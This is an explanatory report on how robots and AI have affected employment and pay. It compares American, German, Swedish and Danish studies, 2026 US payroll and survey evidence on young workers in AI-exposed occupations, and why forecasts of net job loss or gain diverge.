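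In areas with one more robot per thousand workers, the employment rate fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent relative to other areas. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate smaller national declines of 0.2 percentage points in the employment rate and 0.42 per cent in wages, because robots also make goods cheaper for people in other areas. The national estimate amounts to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. American industry added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the total loss was about 400,000 jobs, or about 0.3 per cent of US employment in 2007. The losses were heaviest in manufacturing and among workers without a university degree.

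Germany used far more robots, but its total employment did not fall. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), using German social security records from 1994 to 2014. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, about 275,000 in all. New service jobs made up for these losses.

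German factories shed these jobs mainly by hiring fewer young people. Existing workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often with new tasks. Young people adapted by choosing university over vocational training more often. The earlier version also found that robots lowered the earnings of machine operators with vocational qualifications and raised those of managers.

Nobody has shown exactly why the two countries differed, but several reasons are plausible. German law makes dismissals expensive, and most large manufacturers have works councils that negotiate over job cuts and retraining on employees' behalf. German unions have often accepted smaller pay rises in return for job security. German carmakers also export much of what they build, so when robots cut their costs, they could sell more abroad and keep more people at work. German firms also make many industrial robots,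 whereas American factories bought most of theirs from abroad.

Neither study directly measures what robots did to national employment, and a local comparison can make the national loss look too large or too small. Suppose a factory in one town installs robots and cuts 100 jobs. If cheaper goods leave customers with money that creates 60 jobs in a second town, the gap between the towns is 160 jobs, but the country has lost only 40. If the robots instead let the factory take orders from a rival in the second town, which then cuts 60 jobs, the gap is only 40, but the country has lost 160.

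Acemoglu and Restrepo got their national estimate of 0.2 percentage points by adding a model of trade between areas to their local results, so it is less certain than their local estimate. The German finding that service jobs made up for the losses and the comparison of American cities with and without dial telephones are also stronger evidence about local effects than national ones.

### Sudden layoffs and slow decline

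*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, is the best-known study of what workers lose when a job disappears. It uses Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1986 for workers who had been with the same employer for at least six years. It compares the pay of those who left in the early 1980s, when their employer had cut its workforce by 30 per cent or more, with the pay of similar long-serving workers who kept their jobs.

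Five years later, those who left still earned about 25 per cent less than they would otherwise have done. Their earnings had begun to fall about three years before they left, as their employers got into trouble. The losses were large even among workers who found a job in a similar firm, so a change of industry was not the only cause. When long-serving employees leave, they can no longer use the skills that only their employer needed, and they often lose pay that had risen with seniority.

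The sample included only people with some earnings every year, so it left out those who never worked again and probably understates the damage. On the other hand, the early 1980s were a bad time to lose a job in Pennsylvania, where the steel industry was collapsing. Recession and imports caused many of the layoffs, so the study measures the effect of losing a job for any reason, not just automation.

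Workers in shrinking occupations lose much less on average. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) followed the Swedish workforce from 1986 to 2013. It compared young and early-career workers in occupations where employment later fell sharply with similar workers in other occupations. Over the 28 years, workers in the declining occupations earned 2 to 5 per cent less in total, but those who started in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8 to 11 per cent.

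The gap between 25 per cent and 2 to 5 per cent is partly real. When an occupation declines slowly, as on American farms, employers can wait for people to leave, and workers can look for other work while still employed. Sweden also retrains unemployed workers on a large scale. Workers who started near the bottom of their occupation probably had fewer employers competing for them.

But the two studies also measure different things. The American figure averages the losses of people who had lost their jobs, while the Swedish figure includes everyone in the occupation, most of whom were never laid off. If one Swedish worker in ten lost a quarter of their earnings and the other nine lost nothing, the average loss would be 2.5 per cent. So the small Swedish average does not rule out large losses for a minority. An executive who cited it to reassure staff would be right about most of them but could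 be badly wrong about some.

### Speed, age and other jobs nearby

An occupation's slow decline protects its workers only if newcomers stop entering it. The number of handloom weavers did not fall steeply until decades after the first successful power looms, but people kept taking up the trade until about 1820 and drove down one another's pay. In Germany, factories hired fewer young people, which left more of the remaining work for those already there.

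High staff turnover helps too, but mainly protects the people who would have left anyway. Up to 40 per cent of telephone operators quit each year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring could have halved its staff in about sixteen months without dismissing anyone. But most who left were young women who did not expect to stay long. Operators over 25 were more likely to have made the job a career, and they suffered most when it disappeared.

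Age does not always matter so much. In Pennsylvania, workers' losses depended only slightly on age and much more on their industry and local conditions. But older workers have fewer years left to recover.

Losing a job costs workers much more when the economy is weak. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimate that American men who lost a long-held job in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the rest of their careers if national unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8 per cent. This makes Briggs's finding that companies save automation layoffs for downturns more worrying, because workers laid off then lose the most.

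Employers can avoid many of these losses by hiring less instead, as British executives say they mostly plan to do with AI. This spares existing staff but makes it harder for young people to start a career. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadian men who left university during a typical recession earned about 9 per cent less at first and took around ten years to catch up. Many did so by moving to better employers once hiring recovered. If employers stop hiring for an occupation because of AI, they may never resume, so young people shut out of it may have to catch up in a different one.

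## What do employment figures show about AI so far?

American employment figures up to November 2026 show no large overall loss of jobs to AI, but employers are hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work AI does best. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

US unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But the number of people with jobs did not rise over that year.

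| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a job | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| People looking for work | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| People neither working nor looking | 103.1 million | 105.3 million |
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Employment rate | 59.6% | 59.3% |

Unemployment fell because the labour force shrank by about a million people. Some retired, and others may have stopped looking for work. The bureau revises its population estimates every year, so the changes are approximate.

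Employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the year to October and cut 6,000 in November. The economist Dean Baker points out that net immigration is close to zero, so even the latest three-month average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough, by most estimates, to keep unemployment from rising (Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026)). A low unemployment rate is therefore weaker evidence of strong demand for workers than it was when the workforce was growing quickly.

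Enough people now use AI at work for it to affect employment. Close to half of American workers do, according to surveys cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). In Texas, two-thirds of firms surveyed in May 2026 said they used AI, up from 40 per cent two years earlier, according to *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Dodini and Smith). But a firm can count as a user even if AI does very little of its work. Dodini and Smith estimate from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude that AI can automate only about 5 per cent of a medical records technician's tasks.

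### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4 per cent. The researchers conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses across the economy.

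Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since 2022 has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and risen by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (with 2022 as 100, 89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). That shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

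Total employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026. The 19 per cent figure is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For every 100 workers in this age group in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 were in the others. By June 2026, there were about 51 in the two most exposed groups and 47 in the others.

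A large gap can appear even if nobody is out of work. If five of those 57 people had taken less exposed jobs instead, and total employment had stayed at 100, exposed jobs would have fallen from 57 to 52 and other jobs would have risen from 43 to 48. The same calculation would then give a shortfall of 18 per cent. The gap is good evidence that young people are doing different work, but not that there is less work for them.

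The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than more dismissals. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their employer has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, but hiring has fallen further in the most exposed. There may be exceptions, since researchers using Californian unemployment claims found some signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

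Two findings suggest that AI is a cause. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them, not in those where they mainly use it to help with their own work. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19 per cent for the most exposed fifth of occupations. But those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

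### Interest rates and the date of the downturn

Two economists at Google object that the downturn began too early for AI to have caused it. Online job advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply over the rest of the year, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had begun raising interest rates in March, which made borrowing and expanding more expensive for companies. The economists argue that employment fell later because firms had already stopped replacing people who left.

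A hiring freeze quickly reduces the number of workers aged 22 to 25, even if employers dismiss nobody, because about a quarter of them turn 26 each year. It affects older age groups less, because younger workers keep moving into them.

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Morgan Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, also before ChatGPT's release. They also found from online career profiles that people who graduated from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier graduates to start in exposed jobs.

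Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends had diverged before ChatGPT, but they don't think this explains what happened later. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment grew faster in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. By mid-2020 it had gained about 13 percentage points on that group compared with 2018–19, but by November 2022 it had lost this gain. The exposed occupations then fell about 17 points further behind, which the undoing of a pandemic boom would not explain. They kept losing ground after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

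The researchers also adjusted their results for several other possible causes. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
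| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8, not statistically significant |

The interest-rate adjustment is not fully convincing, because the researchers based their measure of sensitivity to rates on the effects of rate changes before 2020, which were strongest in industries that produce goods. It may miss what higher rates did to software companies and consultancies, where many exposed jobs are. The critics have a good case for 2022 and perhaps 2023, but interest rates are a poor explanation for a gap that was still widening in 2026.

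Adjusting for education reduces the gap most. This may remove effects unrelated to AI, since the pandemic disrupted students' schooling and the market for graduates may have weakened for other reasons. But AI is especially good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment could also remove part of AI's effect. The researchers therefore treat 18 and 9 points as the ends of a range.

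Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York call remote work the key driver of higher unemployment among recent graduates, according to AP's *Young and unemployed?* (2026). CIO Dive reports that in jobs people can do from home, unemployment rose by one percentage point among younger workers and fell slightly among older ones. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so employers may prefer people with experience. Remote work may explain some of the weakness, but the payroll gap also appears in jobs people cannot do from home.

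### Recent graduates in summer 2026

The payroll gap looks much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP sample, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. The 2-point gap is not statistically different from zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration.

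ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average American employer, and the sample leaves out new firms, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to companies outside the sample. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights its 2024 survey, which accounts for a little of the difference. Government employment records by age and industry show a change in the same direction as the payroll data, but the 19 per cent figure is not an estimate for the whole country.

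In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for an increase in unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, because new graduates are looking for work, so the researchers compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

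One study found no significant increase in unemployment among young graduates in 2026, either compared with previous years or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase that year.

However, the survey could have missed a moderate rise. If it reached 1,500 such graduates in a month and their true unemployment rate was 7 per cent, chance alone could easily move the measured rate by 1.3 points in either direction. Pooling three months of data narrows that range only slightly, because many of the same people answer the survey each month. The results are strong evidence against a sudden surge in graduate unemployment, but weaker evidence against a rise of about a point.

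### Finding work takes longer

The job-finding rate, the share of people without a job who start one in a given month, has fallen for three years, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026). Among unemployed people, the decline is pronounced for graduates and those of prime working age, which is unusual when the economy is growing.

*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, Richmond Fed, 2026) separates people who almost always have a job from those who lose jobs more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for the first group and 2 points for the second. During the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, the rates fell by 19 and 10 points. Since 2023, the job-finding rate has fallen most in occupations exposed to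 AI, which include programming, financial analysis and engineering.

But few unemployed people are experienced workers from exposed occupations. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) calculates that this group accounts for at most a third of the decline in the rate at which people leave unemployment, while workers from less exposed occupations account for about half. The economists attribute the extra decline among exposed workers to AI, but their data show only that these workers fared worse. Hiring in the same occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and the end of that boom may explain some of the difference. Even if AI had caused all of this group's difficulties, most of the national slowdown would need another explanation.

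In the Cleveland Fed's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) also reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster than others. Some of this may continue an older trend. According to Business Journal Daily, Kaymak's earlier research found that before 2000 young graduates spent less time unemployed than people who had only finished high school, and that this advantage has since narrowed.

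*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Dallas Fed analysis by Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco, uses the Current Population Survey to study people aged 20 to 24. The share working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 per cent in November 2022 to 15.5 per cent in September 2025. Fewer people were entering these jobs directly from outside the labour force, as students do when they graduate, but unemployed young people from exposed occupations found work at about the same rate as others.

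Atkinson and Yamco calculate that even if everyone missing from these exposed jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points, or about 170,000 people in today's labour force. That number is small nationally but matters a great deal to graduates trying to start a career.

Employers' job advertisements show a similar decline in demand. Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry, so a slump in technology companies alone would not explain their result. Texan firms posted about 5 per cent fewer jobs in an occupation by the end of 2023, and 8 per cent fewer by early 2025, for every additional 10 percentage points of its tasks that AI could automate. National data gave similar results. The researchers estimate that AI reduced total online job postings in Texas by 2.6 per cent in 2025.

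A general shortage of vacancies seems to have hurt young people more than AI has. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) examined five possible causes of their worsening prospects between April 2023 and December 2025. The fall in total job openings explained the largest share of the change. Demand for AI-related jobs explained a smaller but meaningful share, particularly for new graduates.

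### 1.5 million missing office jobs

The largest recent estimate of a job shortfall comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and its partner RAISE US. They calculate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

The size of this shortfall depends on how fast white-collar employment would have grown without AI. If growth would have slowed anyway by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, for example because fewer people were joining the workforce, the entire 1.5 million shortfall would disappear. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

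White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to the same report. This figure is less speculative because it measures an actual decline rather than a shortfall from a trend line, but it doesn't identify the cause. The fall also looks larger because April 2023 came soon after a hiring boom.

Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI's effect is far smaller, at 11,000 net jobs lost a month in the most affected industries. That comes to about 130,000 a year, or less than 0.1 per cent of US employment. A monthly loss of 11,000 would be invisible in the national total, because revisions to the monthly figures can be larger. The bureau's latest report lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000.

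The Yale Budget Lab measures disruption by calculating what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore the mix of jobs that existed when a technology arrived. It then compares the result with earlier periods, such as the spread of the internet. In 2025, the mix was changing slightly faster than in those periods, but it had sped up before ChatGPT was released. Money reports that the lab and its partner, the Brookings Institution, found AI's effect on the overall job market almost impossible to discern.

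This method would probably miss the 11 per cent fall that the payroll study found. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and only a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. A fall of that size among so few people changes the mix of all jobs by well under one percentage point.

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory similarly found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. They measured exposure partly by what people use Claude for. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14 per cent lower than in 2022, but the drop was only just statistically significant.

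McCrory's July 2026 forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year has held so far, as the rate has fallen from 4.2 per cent in June to 4.0 per cent. The forecast is compatible with the payroll study, because a hiring problem among young office workers is too small to move the national rate much.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

Most American studies compare occupations that AI might affect. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard instead asked 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces whether they used chatbots, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey, in late 2023 and 2024, covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, journalists and customer-support staff.

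By 2024 most employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots, but neither pay nor recorded hours had changed significantly in any of the 11 occupations. The researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent across them. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3 per cent of their working time. Savings that small would give an employer little reason to cut jobs.

The Danish records are better than anything comparable in the United States, and asking workers whether they use AI avoids having to guess how exposed they are to it. But the results cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before AI agents became common at work. Following people who already have a job also misses those whom employers never hired, and the American evidence of harm is strongest for that group.

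### Pay

AI might lower pay without reducing the number of jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They report that real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI, but they found no detectable effect on employment. Low-paid workers lost the most, while top earners had no significant loss. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lost a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

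This finding is more credible because it is awkward for Slok, who has argued that AI will create more jobs. But the payroll study found little difference in basic salaries between more and less exposed jobs, and the Dallas Fed reports that wages in exposed sectors are not falling. The studies cover different groups of workers, and the payroll figures leave out bonuses, overtime and tips. Pay may therefore be lower in some jobs, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for reduced hiring.

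### Why careful studies disagree

Many of the studies conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. Suppose a computer science graduate can't find a programming job in 2026 but would have found one in 2022. The table shows how what she does next affects three of the measures.

| What she does instead | Payroll count of exposed jobs | Graduate unemployment | Unemployment by occupation |
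|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a café | One fewer | Not unemployed | Not unemployed |
| Looks for work after a student job in a café | One fewer | Unemployed | Unemployed café worker |
| Wants a job but isn't looking yet | One fewer | Counted only in the wider measure | Not unemployed |
| Returns to university | One fewer | Left out | Not unemployed |

When companies hire fewer graduates as programmers, the number of programmers on their payrolls falls whatever those graduates do next, but the graduate unemployment rate may not change. Studies of unemployment by occupation never count these graduates as unemployed programmers, because the Current Population Survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, as Atkinson and Yamco point out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Fairlie and Wu could both be right if most graduates who miss out on jobs exposed to AI find other work or go back to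 studying.

The size of the decline also depends on the starting date. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen about 30 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed since mid-2020, but only about 17 or 18 points since either 2018–19 or November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Much of the larger decline, which is measured from the height of the pandemic boom, cannot be due to ChatGPT.

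Researchers also measure exposure differently. The Richmond Fed economists based their measure on AI patents, whereas the payroll study used ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by between 10 and 13 per cent each time. Their result therefore depends less on the measure of exposure than on the comparison group or the adjustment for education.

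### What executives can claim from the figures

Executives can fairly say that total employment has not collapsed, that experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI have mostly kept them, and that graduate unemployment did not surge in summer 2026. But the figures do not support Huang's description of talk about AI reducing jobs as "complete nonsense", because several independent sources show weaker hiring in exposed work, and AI is a plausible cause of part of it. The figures also do not show that AI has created enough jobs to make up for any it has eliminated, because nobody has measured how many it has created.

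Amodei can fairly say that he named the right group, since the decline is largest among young people in office work. But the decline is much smaller than he warned. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups has fallen by about 3 per cent a year since November 2022. For half of those jobs to be gone by May 2030, the decline would have to speed up to about 14 per cent a year. These groups are only a rough match for the "entry-level white-collar jobs" in his forecast, and for the forecast to come true, AI would have to cause the whole decline.

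Three and a half years of figures are a poor guide to AI's long-run effect on jobs. Companies can stop hiring within weeks but may need years to develop new products and recruit people to make them, so early data could overstate lasting losses. The data could also understate them, because much of it concerns AI systems weaker than those now on sale, and employers have not yet gone through a recession with the newer ones. The number of handloom weavers kept rising for more than a decade after the first successful power looms appeared.

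People who were 22 to 25 in late 2022 may provide an earlier test. Most are now 26 to 30, and in that age group employment has grown 5 to 7 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The estimate depends on which firms the researchers include, and the smaller figure is not statistically significant. If the gap closes over the next few years, employers will have delayed these workers' careers, but if it widens as the group ages, many of them may never enter the occupations they trained for.

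## Why do forecasts of net job loss or gain disagree?

Most of the numbers people quote about AI and jobs estimate how much work AI could do or how many people might lose their jobs. They leave out jobs created elsewhere, so they are not forecasts of net employment. Economists who do forecast net employment have to guess how quickly employers will adopt AI and how much new work will follow, and they have little data on either.

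### How to build a net forecast

Forecasters usually start with exposure, because surveys of what people do at work make it the easiest part to estimate. Some of the exposed work will not be worth automating, since software costs money to buy, adapt and check. Employers will take years to automate the rest. Lower prices will then raise sales and bring back some jobs, and new kinds of work will add others. Displaced workers also need time to move into those jobs, so the net loss or gain depends on the year in which the forecast ends.

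The table describes an imaginary country with 100 million jobs, where AI could do 25 per cent of the work. Automation would save money for two-fifths of that work, equivalent to 10 million jobs. Every scenario assumes that higher sales restore 40 per cent of the lost jobs. The scenarios differ only in the speed of adoption and the amount of new work. The figures are in millions of jobs after ten years.

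| | Slow adoption, much new work | Slow adoption, little new work | Fast adoption, much new work | Fast adoption, little new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 10 million that employers automate | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Jobs lost | −5 | −5 | −9 | −9 |
| Jobs restored by higher sales | +2 | +2 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| Jobs in new kinds of work | +4 | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Net change | +1 | −1 | −1.4 | −3.4 |

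An exposure of 25 per cent is therefore compatible with a million more jobs or 3.4 million fewer. Even the country in the first column, which gains jobs overall, could be short of them for years. If it lost all 5 million jobs in the first five years and gained the 6 million replacements evenly over ten, it would be 2 million jobs short after five years.

Researchers also disagree about how exposed jobs are to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, describes Torsten Slok's comparison of five measures of exposure. Two use records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The other three use experts' judgements, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. These three give higher figures because they ignore whether anyone has adopted AI for the task. The five measures disagree most about jobs that people often call doomed,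 such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Forecasters also need to know which kind of measure they are using, because a forecast that starts from actual use and then subtracts something for slow adoption counts slow adoption twice.

### 47 per cent or 9 per cent

The best-known estimate comes from *The Future of Employment* by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013), which put 47 per cent of American workers in occupations at high risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two".

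Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, based on descriptions of each one. They then gave an algorithm these labels and nine official ratings of what each occupation demands, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The algorithm learned from these to calculate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the data. Frey and Osborne classed those above 70 per cent as high risk.

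"The Future of Employment" hid half of its labels for which jobs could be automated from its algorithm, which reproduced them fairly accurately. This shows that the researchers' judgements were consistent, but they could still be wrong. The paper expected creative work to be safe for decades, yet chatbots now write and draw. It also put most transport workers in the first wave of automation, but the United States still has about three million truck drivers.

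Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to forecast" how the mix of occupations would change. Their study covers only what machines could take over and does not estimate adoption, extra sales or new work.

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) estimated that 9 per cent of jobs in the United States were at high risk of automation, the same as the average across 21 countries. It started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities but linked them to a survey in which workers described their own tasks. People in the same occupation often do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but only 24 per cent of these clerks do their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople a 92 per cent chance, but only 4 per cent of them work without such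 interaction.

The two results are closer than they look, because both count only jobs with an automation risk above 70 per cent. Arntz and her colleagues' method moved many jobs from the extremes towards the middle. A job whose estimated risk fell from 90 to 65 per cent dropped out of the count, although automation was still more likely than not. Some of that shift is probably a statistical effect, since a model's predictions usually vary less than the data behind them. According to beSpacific, a later OECD study put 14 per cent of jobs in 32 countries above 70 per cent and another 32 per cent between 50 and 70 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the OECD figure would have been 46 per cent. Frey and Osborne's figure would have risen too, but the OECD's would have looked much less like a refutation of it.

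Customer contact may also protect fewer jobs than the lower figure implies, because an employer can have fewer clerks do that part of the work.

Arntz and colleagues did not treat their 9 per cent as a forecast of job losses because, they argued, employers adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and technology also creates jobs. They concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, but they based this on their reading of earlier research rather than calculating it from the 9 per cent.

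### Blinder's list of offshorable jobs

Economists have already been able to check one such estimate. In 2007 Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, estimated that people abroad could do 22 to 29 per cent of American jobs, either already or within a decade or two. According to Frey and Osborne, who borrowed part of his approach, he scored each occupation from its description and admitted that the scores were subjective.

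In 2019 Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the freelancing company Upwork, studied what had happened to the occupations on Blinder's list. He found that the jobs had not moved abroad in large numbers. Many of the people in them had instead started working from home in the United States. Upwork profits from remote work, but official surveys also show that remote work had grown.

Blinder said "potentially" offshorable, so the check doesn't prove him wrong, though it does count against reading his estimate as a forecast. He may well have been right that the work could be done from a screen anywhere, but employers also had to consider language, law, time zones and the difficulty of managing people far away. Some of those obstacles don't apply to software, which is a reason not to expect exactly the same outcome from AI.

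### The IMF, Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu

The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and about 60 per cent in rich countries. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, repeated the figures at Davos in January 2026 and compared AI to a tsunami. But the IMF's economists expected AI to help workers, such as surgeons and judges, in about half of the exposed jobs in rich countries. The 60 per cent figure therefore measures exposure to AI, not job losses.

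Goldman Sachs published a similar figure in 2023, calculating that AI could automate work equal to 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. Joseph Briggs's forecast of 15 million displaced American workers over a decade goes further because it covers actual job losses, but it is still a gross figure.

The unemployment those losses would cause depends on how long people take to find other work. At 1.5 million losses a year, if each person needed three months, about 375,000 people would be unemployed because of AI at any one time, or 0.2 per cent of today's labour force. If each needed a year, the share would be 0.9 per cent. If the same 15 million lost their jobs within three years and needed a year each, the share would be nearly 3 per cent, and with so many people looking, finding work might take longer than a year.

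Daron Acemoglu is known for the lowest estimate of AI's effect on the economy. In 2024 he used research suggesting that AI could do about 20 per cent of the work in the United States. He assumed that automating 23 per cent of that work would be profitable within ten years, which comes to 4.6 per cent of all tasks. This is the "5 per cent" that Suleyman cited in October 2026. Acemoglu put the average cost saving on those tasks at about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the two figures (0.046 × 0.144) gives a rise of about 0.66 per cent over the decade in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

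That comes to about 0.07 percentage points a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two higher estimates, 0.25 to 0.6 points by OECD economists and 0.5 to 1.3 points by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Aghion and Bunel's range depends on how fast firms adopt AI and how many tasks are worth automating. Acemoglu took his 23 per cent from a study of what it costs to automate visual inspection with AI. A newer estimate for language models could be very different, and his result would change in proportion.

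Acemoglu's estimate says nothing direct about jobs, and people who quote it as reassurance misread it, since "so-so" technology can displace people too.

He has also become more worried. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would "definitely" be able to do 10 per cent of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. He still considered Amodei's claims about entry-level jobs unrealistic. The newsletter summarized his remark as a prediction of "10 percent job displacement", but his quoted words described what AI could do.

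### Two forecasts that give a net total

The World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, published the most widely quoted net figure in January 2025. It expected employers to create 170 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and eliminate 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. It had asked more than 1,000 large employers about their plans and applied the answers to official data on 1.2 billion jobs.

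Very little of that gain comes from AI. The forum attributed 11 million new jobs and 9 million lost jobs to AI and information processing, a net gain of 2 million. Its total also reflects ageing populations, the cost of living, climate policy and everything else employers expected to affect them. Farm workers accounted for roughly 35 million of the new jobs, but few of the employers in the survey run the small farms where most of the world's farm workers are.

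The forum's previous report, in 2023, predicted a net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027. It covered fewer jobs and a different period, but the change from loss to gain within two years suggests that the total depends heavily on what employers expect that year. Like the executives in the central bank surveys, these employers cannot report the plans of firms that don't exist yet.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) shows the United States gaining 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, an increase of 3.5 per cent. The bureau's economists reach this figure by projecting the size of the labour force and assuming that nearly everyone in it will have a job in 2035, so an executive who cited it as official support for an assurance would be relying on that assumption. They also assume that technology will progress as it has in the past. If AI made every industry more productive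 by the same amount, they would project higher output and exactly the same number of jobs. They warn that their methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than before.

The projections are more useful for comparing occupations. The bureau expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,100, or 4 per cent, and computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 per cent. It has also begun to publish AI exposure categories. TechInformed rightly says that these rank where AI can help with or complete more tasks and do not predict which jobs will disappear.

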